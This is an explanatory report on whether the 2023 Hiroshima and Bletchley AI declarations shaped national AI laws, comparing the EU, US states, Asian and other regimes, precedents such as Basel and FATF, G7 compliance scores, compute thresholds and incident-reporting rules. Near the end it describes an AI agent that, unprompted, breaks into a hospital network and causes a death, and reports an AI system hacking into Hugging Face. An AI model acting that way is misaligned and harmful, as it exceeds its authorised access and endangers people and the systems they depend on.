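Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its safety chapter singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three are in Recital 110, so the declarations probably had some effect on the selection, although by then almost every expert on frontier AI would have named the same three.

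The main requirement in this chapter of the EU's code is that each company write a framework setting out how it will assess severe risks and when it will act on them. Companies had promised such frameworks in the Seoul commitments, whereas the Hiroshima code sets no level of risk at which a developer must act. The requirement therefore probably came from company practice and the Seoul commitments rather than from either 2023 declaration.

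### The United States

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 released its code. The order required developers of very large models to tell the government how they trained and tested them. The administration had been working on the order for months, as the White House confirmed in September, so the G7 code did not come first.

Here too, national policy more likely shaped the international text than the other way round. Biden's executive order told the secretary of state to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made. The administration was trying to get other countries to adopt its policy, and the Hiroshima code was one result.

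President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This broke no promise in the Hiroshima or Bletchley texts, since neither called for the United States to issue one. The reporting duty ended with the order because Congress had not put it into a statute. In March 2026 there was still no federal AI law, although the outline of one had begun to appear, according to *AI規制・法令対応情報の収集・分析* (2026), a survey by the Japanese AI quality group AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ.

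US states acted in the meantime. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers.

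Much of this resembles the Hiroshima code, which also calls for transparency reports, risk policies and information about incidents. But the law doesn't cite the code, and industry practice is a closer source. In the opening findings, California's legislators noted that major developers already commonly published such frameworks, though not consistently enough to protect the public. In effect, the legislature required all large companies to do what the most careful ones did voluntarily.

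The word "frontier" is not evidence of Bletchley's influence either. The companies had already used it in their July 2023 pledges.

Bletchley may still have influenced Californian law indirectly. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In the week before the Bletchley summit, several leading companies published their safety policies at the British government's request. At the Seoul summit, which wouldn't have happened without Bletchley, companies jointly promised to publish such frameworks. If more companies published frameworks as a result, Californian legislators would have found it easier to make them compulsory, since few large developers could call the requirement unreasonable.

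This seems plausible, and would be a good example of soft law becoming hard law. Confirming it would require showing that Californian legislators or their advisers relied on the Seoul commitments, or that several companies would not have written frameworks without them. Even then, the summits and the companies would deserve most of the credit, since the Bletchley Declaration itself asks so little of companies.

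New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The evidence that California's law shaped New York's is much clearer than any evidence that the declarations shaped either.

### Canada and Britain

Canada published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 released the Hiroshima texts. The Canadian government presented it partly as a contribution to the G7 talks then under way, so here too national policy probably influenced the declaration.

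Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, before the declarations, with duties for "high-impact" systems. In autumn 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments, including rules for general-purpose systems. One stated aim was to bring the bill closer to the EU's AI legislation. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament. There was little clear reason to expect the G7 code to help it pass, because most of the opposition was about domestic matters, such as how little the government had consulted before writing it.

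Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and still has no general AI statute. Its March 2023 policy relied on existing regulators. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July but has not passed a bill.

Signing the Bletchley Declaration did not lead Britain to legislate against the dangers of AI, although its government had done the most to persuade others of them. Critics who think declarations delay law could cite Britain, but the delay has other possible causes, including the wish to attract AI investment and to stay on good terms with the United States. Britain had also chosen its light approach seven months before the Declaration, so its example does not show that signing delayed legislation.

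### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, in December 2024. The Act came after the declarations and could have been influenced by them, particularly because South Korea had hosted the second AI summit that May and belongs to the Friends Group. It requires labels on AI-generated content and safety measures for the largest models, and sets extra requirements for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. It also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis.

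The institute is the best evidence of the summits' influence, because South Korea agreed at Seoul to the idea of cooperating through such bodies. The rest of the Act has older origins. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier combined bill, with special rules for high-risk uses, in February 2023, before the Hiroshima process began but almost two years after the European Commission published its proposal. The Act names neither declaration, and its separate tier for sensitive uses has no equivalent in the G7's eleven actions.

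China's binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, before either declaration existed, and followed earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Providers must control the political content their systems generate, and some must register their services and undergo security assessments.

AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ describes China as taking the OECD principles into account while setting its own, including one on upholding its political system. China's later AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, mentions the risk that people lose control of AI, which was also a Bletchley theme. But the framework's stated purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before Bletchley. Signing the Declaration doesn't seem to have changed China's rules.

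### Did governments copy the EU, or follow their own politics?

European law is the main alternative to the declarations as an explanation for national AI laws. Data protection provides a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded in 2022 that more than five countries had already passed laws influenced by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied only since 2018. They also found that it had some influence on the laws of China and several American states.

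The same four tests can be applied to the AI Act. Canada does well on citation, because its government openly said it wanted to move closer to the EU. South Korea does reasonably well on structure, since both its law and the EU's reserve their strictest duties for sensitive uses and add rules for the largest models. Neither country copied the Act, though: South Korea, for example, has no list of banned uses like the EU's, and its fines are far lower.

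The theory does not explain Japan's case well. The advisory panels studied the AI Act closely and then recommended a different kind of law, partly because they feared that strict rules would make cautious Japanese companies even slower to innovate. Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, recalls that in early 2024 major new rules seemed imminent in the leading economies. By the time the panels reported, Trump had revoked the American order, and there was no longer a general move towards regulation that Japan might have followed.

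Domestic politics seems to best explain whether and when a government legislated. Newsom's veto, the end of a parliamentary session in Canada, public anxiety in Japan and a change of president in the United States all had immediate effects. Neither the declarations nor the AI Act can explain these events.

But domestic politics explains less about what a law contains than about why a government decides to write one. Officials who have a few weeks to list the risks of advanced AI will look for a list that someone has already negotiated. The EU's drafters found one in the Hiroshima code, and Japan's found a set of international norms their own government had helped to write. The declarations probably had most of their influence by giving busy drafters acceptable language. That explains why the influence is easiest to find in recitals, footnotes and guidelines.

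### What quantitative studies have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the Hiroshima or Bletchley texts on national law. Researchers have counted and compared many AI policy documents, but not to measure that effect.

Much of this work uses topic models, programs that find groups of words that often occur together and treat each group as a theme. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviews several examples. One early study used the method to sort 12 national AI strategies by their priorities, but those were among the first that governments published, so they can't show the effect of a text from 2023. Another compared policies from China, the EU and the United States and found significant differences in what they emphasised. A topic model could show that two laws both deal with safety, but not whether one took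 the subject from the other.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It codes the goals, approaches and principles in each strategy to test whether national strategies became more alike over time and whether they matched their region's strategy. Countries in the African Union matched their regional strategy most closely. EU members agreed with theirs on regulation and economics but less on human-centred values, and results for the Nordic and Baltic countries were mixed. This is evidence that belonging to a regional body doesn't guarantee similar policies. But strategies are plans, not laws, and the study compares countries with their regions, so it can't measure the effect of a G7 text.

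Text comparison would be a better method. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes research that traces how legislators copy language between American AI bills by measuring the bills' similarity and identifying model text that several of them reuse. The paper's own instrument instead scores how relevant a policy is to five areas, including antitrust and national security. The researchers applied it mainly to American policies, with a few from the EU and Britain.

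A researcher could adapt the copying method to the declarations by collecting AI laws and their drafts from many countries and searching them for phrases in the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts. The researcher would need to exclude every phrase that also appears in an earlier document, including the OECD principles, the July 2023 pledges and the drafts of the AI Act. Otherwise, the researcher would credit the G7 with language that American companies had agreed to first.

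Translation would make borrowing harder to detect, since a Japanese or Korean drafter could borrow an idea without leaving matching words. Comparing the laws of Friends Group members with those of other countries would also be hard to interpret, because governments choose to join, and those that do may already have similar policies. With so few comprehensive AI laws in force, no statistical result would be very firm. For now, comparing individual drafts, as with Recital 110, is probably more informative.

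### The evidence by jurisdiction

The ratings below measure the strength of the evidence that the 2023 declarations influenced the rules, not how strict or effective the rules are.

| Jurisdiction | Order | Citation | Distinctive wording | Would the rules have been different? | Overall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Passes | Hiroshima texts named in the guidelines | Some, on training data | In details; probably not in the decision to legislate | Strong for the guidelines, weaker for the Act |
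| European Union | Passes only for late additions | "International approaches", unnamed | Yes, from both declarations, in Recital 110 | The list of risks, probably; the main duties, probably not | Strong for one passage, weak for the rest |
| California and New York | Passes | None; California refers to company practice | None found | Possibly, through the summits and company frameworks | Weak and indirect |
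| South Korea | Passes, but an earlier bill existed | None in the Act | None found | Perhaps for the safety institute | Weak |
| Canada | Fails for the voluntary code; partly passes for the amended bill | The government cited the EU for the bill | None found | Probably not | Very weak |
| United States, federal order | Fails | The order promoted American commitments abroad | The shared wording began in the United States | No | None; influence ran the other way |
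| China | Fails for the main rules | Its later framework cites a Chinese initiative | None found | Probably not | None |
| Britain | No statute to test | No statute to test | No statute to test | No statute to test | None |

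## What earlier non-binding agreements achieved

Earlier non-binding agreements help show whether the declarations' limited influence on national law so far is a poor result or just an early one. Many countries wrote the OECD's privacy guidelines, the Basel banking accords and the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations into law, though at very different speeds and often without fully applying them.

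These agreements are well known because they spread, so they show what a non-binding text can achieve under good conditions. By contrast, most AI texts have no publicly described means of enforcement or implementation. In a 2021 survey, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 AI soft-law programmes, such as principles, codes and standards, published by the end of 2019, and found such a description for only about three in ten.

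### The OECD privacy guidelines

By 1980, more than a third of the OECD's 24 members had passed data protection laws in response to the spread of computers. The OECD worried that inconsistent laws would stop data from crossing borders, so in September 1980 it adopted guidelines with eight principles. Under two of them, an organisation should specify why it is collecting personal data, and should not use the data for an incompatible purpose unless the person consents or the law allows it.

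The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had most influence on countries that did not yet have a privacy law. *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011), the OECD's 30th-anniversary review, traces several cases. Australia based the 11 principles in its 1988 Privacy Act directly on the guidelines. New Zealand followed in 1993, Japan in 2003 and Mexico in 2010, so these laws came eight to 30 years after the guidelines. On that timetable, it is too early to call the 2023 AI declarations a failure.

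In Canada, a committee of business, government, union and civil society representatives used the guidelines as the starting point for a model code. Parliament then put the code into a statute, which took effect in 2001. Supporters of the Hiroshima process would like to follow the same route.

The OECD calls the guidelines "a remarkable success", but it is judging its own work. The principles would probably have spread to some extent without the guidelines, because the Council of Europe adopted a binding convention with much the same principles in the same month, and the OECD's experts had drawn on the Council's work and on existing national laws. The best evidence of the guidelines' influence is in Australia and Canada, where the borrowing is documented.

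By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). The EU deserves much of the credit for the later ones. CEPA explains that countries adopted European-style rules partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing to and from Europe.

The guidelines did much less to make national rules compatible, although that was one of their two purposes. They set a minimum standard and let each country choose its own mix of legislation and self-regulation. Australia, Canada and New Zealand then presumed that data could be sent abroad, while Japan and South Korea prohibited transfers without consent. The OECD concedes that the guidelines were "less successful" at preventing barriers to data flows.

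After more than 40 years, most countries share a vocabulary for privacy, but their rules still differ, and companies have to comply with each country's separately. The United States now restricts some transfers of bulk personal data to "countries of concern", while China makes companies choose among a security assessment, standard contracts and certification, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

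The American experience suggests caution about relying on company endorsements. The US government wrote to 750 corporations urging them to adopt the OECD guidelines, and by 1983, 182 large companies and trade associations had endorsed them, according to World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*. Yet a 1989 survey of Fortune 500 companies found that 57 percent did not tell employees what records they kept about them, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Industry Does a Poor Job of Protecting Privacy, Study Says*. It also found that 38 percent had no policy on giving employee records to government agencies. Openness about records is one of the OECD principles, although the survey was not specifically about the guidelines. David Linowes, who ran the survey, had chaired a federal commission that concluded in 1977 that industry could be relied on to adopt fair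 practices voluntarily.

### The Basel accords

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors with no power to make law. In 1988 its members, from a dozen rich countries, agreed that by the end of 1992 internationally active banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Ordinary company loans counted in full and most home mortgages at half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

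By the late 1990s, over 100 countries had implemented the accord, although it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Quillin. This took about ten years, much less time than the privacy guidelines took.

One reason is that the people who negotiated the accord also supervised banks at home. A supervisor who already had the power to set capital rules could often apply the 8 percent ratio without waiting for a new law.

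Countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its standards for other reasons. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, large banks in Nigeria pressed for later versions of the standards because they wanted to expand abroad, although regulators feared for weaker local banks. Vietnam's regulators wanted a "common language" with the supervisors of foreign banks that were entering the country. Regulators elsewhere felt peer pressure to adopt what many called the gold standard. Poorer countries also adopted more of the standards when their banks and regulators dealt directly with those of countries that had already adopted them.

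In a 2015 survey, 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee were implementing parts of the second accord, Basel II, or preparing to. Many countries chose the parts that suited them. Even committee members were selective. The United States had promoted Basel II more than anyone, but had not implemented it when the financial crisis began.

Banks could also comply with the 1988 accord without becoming safer. A loan to a failing company required as much capital as a loan to a strong one, so a bank could take more risk, earn more interest and still report a capital ratio of 8 percent. Outside assessors routinely review countries against the committee's separate Core Principles for bank supervision, but there is "surprisingly little empirical evidence" that compliance makes banking systems more stable, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread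 but selective adoption*.

National versions of the Basel rules are also diverging again. Tran (2025), in *Basel III endgame*, describes inconsistent implementation of the latest reforms, and Davies (2025), in *Basel consensus, reforms under pressure by US banks*, wrote that the United States was breaking from them in an increasingly obvious way. Even a precise standard backed by expert supervisors can evidently lose the support of the most powerful country that agreed to it.

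### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 had already set up a much stronger system than the Hiroshima process. In 1989 it created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes non-binding recommendations against money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. The task force published its first set in 1990. A year later the EU adopted a directive that cited the task force's work and required banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to the recommendations.

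FATF's main tool is peer review. Assessors from other countries study a government's laws, visit the country and question officials. They grade technical compliance (whether the right laws and powers exist) separately from effectiveness (whether, for instance, the police investigate money laundering and courts convict people for it). Member governments then discuss the report. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list", where it agrees to fix them by set dates under closer monitoring. FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls on other countries to apply stricter checks to those on it.

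FATF's two grades matter because governments can pass laws faster than they can change how their police work, so a grade for laws alone can miss weak enforcement. FATF found Qatar's technical compliance "very strong", for example, but wanted important improvements in its law enforcement response to money laundering, according to a FATF text published by Politicsweb.

Countries listed by FATF have typically improved their compliance within a reasonable time, but researchers disagree about why. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors learn from the lists which countries are risky and may then withhold money, which gives those countries' governments a reason to comply. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, call the evidence for this effect mixed.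 The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) points out that FATF requires banks to make enhanced checks only for countries on the black list, so any harm from grey-listing has to come from banks' own caution or from other rules.

Both sides could be partly right. A finance minister who expects investors to leave may act quickly enough to keep them. A study of capital flows would then find little effect, even though the threat had worked.

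The system is also unequal. FATF has listed 87 countries over the years, and only three of those on the list in mid-2025 (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands) were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Weaker institutions in poorer countries may explain some of this imbalance, but a similar list for AI would strengthen the complaint that rich countries write rules for everyone else.

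| Agreement | How it spread | Time from text to law | Adoption | Gap between paper and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD privacy guidelines, 1980 | Legislators borrowed the principles; the EU market later added pressure | 8 to 30 years in the cases above | Most OECD members; 172 countries now have privacy laws, many on the EU model | Companies endorsed the principles, but many large employers did not follow similar practices |
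| Basel accord, 1988 | Supervisors applied it at home; banks abroad wanted the same status | Up to about 10 years | Over 100 countries by the late 1990s | Banks could meet the ratio with riskier loans |
| FATF recommendations, 1990 | Peer review and public listing | 1 year for the first EU directive | More than 200 jurisdictions committed | Some countries have strong laws but weak enforcement |

### How researchers score the G7's promises

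The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments' compliance with G7 summit promises every year since 1996. A government gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The researchers convert an average score to a percentage by adding one, dividing by two and multiplying by 100, so a promise would score 50 percent if every government had started work on it and none had finished.

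G7 compliance scores are fairly high. The average across all summits and subjects is 78 percent (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). The Hiroshima summit scored 96 percent, based on 20 of its 653 commitments (Hazra and Bisagni 2024, *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*), and the 2025 Kananaskis summit scored 80 percent (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*).

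Kirton reports average compliance of 92 percent with the G7's AI commitments and concludes that what leaders promise, "their governments then do back home". But this average covers only four commitments. Another chapter of *G7 France* reports 74 percent compliance, slightly below the G7's usual level, for 22 commitments on digital technology more broadly.

The seven AI commitments the group has scored are also undemanding. Four are in Kirton's average, and three are from later reports, including the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025).

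| Summit | What governments promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around the G7's approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
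| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The perfect score for Hiroshima means that the leaders told ministers to start a process and the ministers did. It does not show that any government or company followed the Code of Conduct, which did not exist when the leaders made that promise. G20 members similarly scored 95 percent on their 2023 promise to promote "further discussions" on AI governance, with full marks for China, Russia and the United States, according to the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024).

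The method's most important limit is that a government can score well for doing what it had already planned. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) states that "strict causality between the summit commitment and compliant action is not required". A government that fulfilled a promise by chance can count as complying. One that had fulfilled it before the summit still gets full marks as long as it does not reverse course. A country that already had an AI investment programme could therefore promise to sustain it, keep the budget unchanged and score +1.

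The choice of commitments may also raise the averages. Researchers pick about 20 per summit and try to make them representative, but they may also consider whether governments could comply within a year and whether information is easy to find. However, giving a government −1 when researchers find no evidence either way lowers the averages.

The Global Governance Program has tried to adjust its compliance scores for ambition, which it judges mainly by a commitment's verb, counting "implement" as ambitious and "continue" as not. For Kananaskis, it reports interim compliance of 78 percent with ambitious commitments and 35 percent with the others, a gap it calls perhaps paradoxical. Most of the gap comes from the scoring method, which halved the second score as a penalty for low ambition. Before the penalty, that score was about 70 percent.

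These scores help identify promises that governments ignored. The lowest score at Kananaskis was 31 percent, for a roadmap on critical minerals markets. A high score is harder to interpret, because it does not show what the government would have done without the summit.

### What the successful cases had in common

Four conditions recur in the older cases, although none of the three agreements had all of them from the start.

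| Condition | Privacy guidelines | Basel, 1988 | FATF | Hiroshima texts | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise text | Partly: eight short principles | Yes: a ratio and a date | Yes: detailed recommendations | Partly: specific actions, many hedged, and no risk threshold | No |
| Monitoring by outsiders | No | Limited | Yes: peer review | No: companies report on themselves and nobody verifies the substance | No |
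| Cost of staying out | Little at first; later the EU restricted data transfers | Yes: banks found it harder to expand abroad | Yes: public listing | Very little | None |
| Domestic agency responsible | Usually a privacy commissioner | Bank supervisors | Financial regulators and police | Ministries promote the code, but none has the job of enforcing it | Safety institutes in some countries, though the declaration does not require them |

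The privacy guidelines suggest that a text can influence national law without outside monitoring or an immediate disadvantage to staying out, if governments can wait decades and accept that their rules will differ. The Hiroshima code is probably closest to this case. It is more detailed than the privacy guidelines but has dated faster. Legislators in 1988 could still use the privacy principles from 1980, whereas the G7's list of AI risks was incomplete within three years because it left out AI agents.

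Basel and FATF worked faster, and the G7 could copy some of their methods. Precision would be the easiest to copy. The G7 could agree on a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must delay release, as the governments in Seoul had planned to do. It could also replace self-reporting with peer review. British and Japanese officials, for example, could examine how the United States oversees its developers, and American officials could do the same for Britain and Japan. FATF's practice of grading rules and their effectiveness separately would be especially useful here, because a company can publish a safety framework without following it.

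A penalty for staying out is the hardest condition to meet. A small country needs access to foreign banks, so it has good reason to fear a bad report. Meta and xAI need no one's approval to train a model, and many governments want access to advanced models more than the leading developers want access to any one small market. Large customers have more influence. In 2024 G7 leaders promised to work towards a brand for organisations that take part in the Reporting Framework, according to Kirton's list of commitments. If governments and banks refused to buy AI from companies without the brand, companies that declined to report would lose sales. Someone would need to check the reports first, or the brand would mostly reward companies for filling in a form.

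## Do the declarations produce rules that work together?

Governments now ask developers of powerful AI models for much the same things: a safety framework, risk assessments, ways to reduce risks and, usually, reports of serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American, European and industry texts, calls this an "emerging global baseline". But a developer still has to satisfy each government separately, because the rules differ on which models and risks they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. No AI regulator appears to accept a test or report made under another country's AI rules in place of one made under its own.

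Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 6 × 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations) and sells it in the European Union, California, New York, South Korea, Japan, Britain and China. China is the least realistic of these markets, since the leading American developers don't offer their models there.

### Where the model crosses a threshold

Several laws use training compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model could be. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The example model used 6 × 10²⁵, so its developer has the full set of duties in the EU. The model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ that California, New York and South Korea set.

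| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Does this cover the example? | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵, or of smaller ones the AI Office designates | Yes | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
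| New York | The same two groups | No | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea | Safety duties above 10²⁶; labelling duties for generative AI of any size | Labelling only | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Anyone who develops or uses AI, mostly through guidance | Yes, without firm duties | September 2025 | None |
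| Britain | No general AI law | Only under general laws, such as data protection | None | None specific to AI |
| China | Generative AI services open to the public, whatever the compute | Yes | August 2023 | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. The EU could fine this company up to $600 million. If the model had been large enough for California's law, one violation there would have cost at most $1 million.

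The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. These duties depend on what a system is for, so the company would face them only if it sold the model for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants. Its duties as the developer of a large model already apply.

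The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations matters because many models fall into it. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between the two thresholds. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, although one commenter thought the largest Claude models might still exceed the threshold.

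A model can be among the most capable in the world and fall outside California's law on frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could have this effect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now argues that regulators should also look at what models can do. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal somewhat more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that mainly restrict themselves.

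A threshold of 10²⁵ in California would also match the EU's, though the two jurisdictions might still measure computing power differently. The EU's AI Act includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but not synthetic data. A model near the threshold could therefore exceed it in the EU but not in California.

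Some legislators expected the thresholds to become outdated. The EU's AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk. California has no such power, but from 2027 its Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's thresholds still make sense.

### The same topics as the Hiroshima code, with different details

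Most duties in these laws correspond to one of the eleven actions in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The table gives the number of the matching action. It leaves out Japan and Britain, where developers follow comparable practices mainly by choice.

| Duty | Hiroshima action | European Union | California and New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | 1 | Yes, including risks to society | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, with a focus on content |
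| Have outsiders test the model | 1 | In the code of practice, with exceptions | No, but disclose whether they did | No | No general duty |
| Report serious incidents | 2 and 4 | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | No fixed deadline | Within hours for some cyber incidents |
| Report on each model | 3 | To the AI Office | To the public | To the ministry, on safety measures | To the authorities, before launch |
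| Write a safety framework | 5 | Yes, with a public summary where necessary | Yes, and publish it | A risk management system | No equivalent |
| Protect the model's weights | 6 | Yes | Describe the protections | No specific duty | General cybersecurity duties |
| Label AI-generated content | 7 | Yes | Under a separate California law | Yes | Yes |

The rules look fairly compatible at this level, but they differ when an engineer has to decide what to test. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. A company that tested its model only for help with weapons and cyberattacks could produce a risk assessment that is good by New York's standards but incomplete by the EU's.

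China's assessment is different again. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, providers test a service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns prohibited political content. A European official could learn almost nothing from the results about whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Both governments could still describe what they require as a safety assessment under the first Hiroshima action.

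The G7 code can't settle these differences because it sets no casualty figure, required tests or reporting deadline. Companies can plan for risk assessment because they know most governments will ask about it, but they still have to read each law to find out what to assess.

US states have different rules on outside testing. CSIS reports that New York's legislators included compulsory outside evaluation in their bill and then removed it, while California's added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In both states, large developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in its frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

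The EU's AI Act does not require outside testing either, but its voluntary code of practice requires it of developers that sign, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the Act's broader duties. If the example company's next model were large enough for Illinois's rules to apply, one independent evaluation could probably serve both the EU and Illinois, but each authority would decide for itself whether the evaluator was good enough.

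None of the eleven Hiroshima actions covers protection for whistleblowers (employees who report dangers). California protects them, as does a general EU directive. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill. An employee in New York may therefore have to look to other laws for the protection that someone doing the same job has in California.

### One incident and seven sets of rules

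At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the company learns that an AI agent running on its model has broken into a hospital's network. Nobody told the agent to do this. The hospital's systems fail permanently, and one patient dies as a result. The table shows when the company would have to report, depending on where the hospital is. The last column assumes the company trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations instead.

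| Jurisdiction | Deadline for the example model | Deadline for the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Wednesday 3 February for the damage to critical infrastructure; 6 February for the breach; 11 February for the death | The same |
| California | None | Tuesday 16 February, or within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
| New York | None | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, or within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
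| South Korea | None | No fixed deadline, but the company needs a system for responding to incidents |
| Japan | None, though the government can ask for information | The same |
| Britain | None specific to AI | The same |
| China | As little as four hours for a serious incident on a provider's own network | The same |

The EU dates come from the code of practice, so they apply to companies that have signed it. The Act itself requires a report without undue delay. The Chinese cybersecurity rule applies to whoever runs the affected network, so in this case the hospital might have to report before the developer does. Similarly, in Britain, if the agent had exposed patients' records, the hospital would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, but that report would concern the data and might include little about the model.

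The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. If a criminal had ordered the attack, the EU's code would still cover a death, a serious breach and damage to critical infrastructure. California and New York might not count the incident, even for the larger model, because the agent would have stayed under its user's control and one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe.

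The company would also report to different offices, with EU reports going to the AI Office and New York reports going to DIGIT, a new office in the state's financial regulator. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. The exemption may encourage companies to be frank, but it also means that officials elsewhere can't get a copy through a public records request.

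One incident has already exposed the gap between the thresholds. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI system had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable in the EU. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law did not cover it, although OpenAI is based in San Francisco. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a 10²⁶ threshold.

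OpenAI then asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The EU's rules also have gaps, since Herbosch warns that future incidents of this kind might not be reportable. The case is a good argument for the shared understanding of incidents that G7 ministers discussed in October 2026, because neither government could expect a report under the Hiroshima code.

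### Attempts to override American state laws

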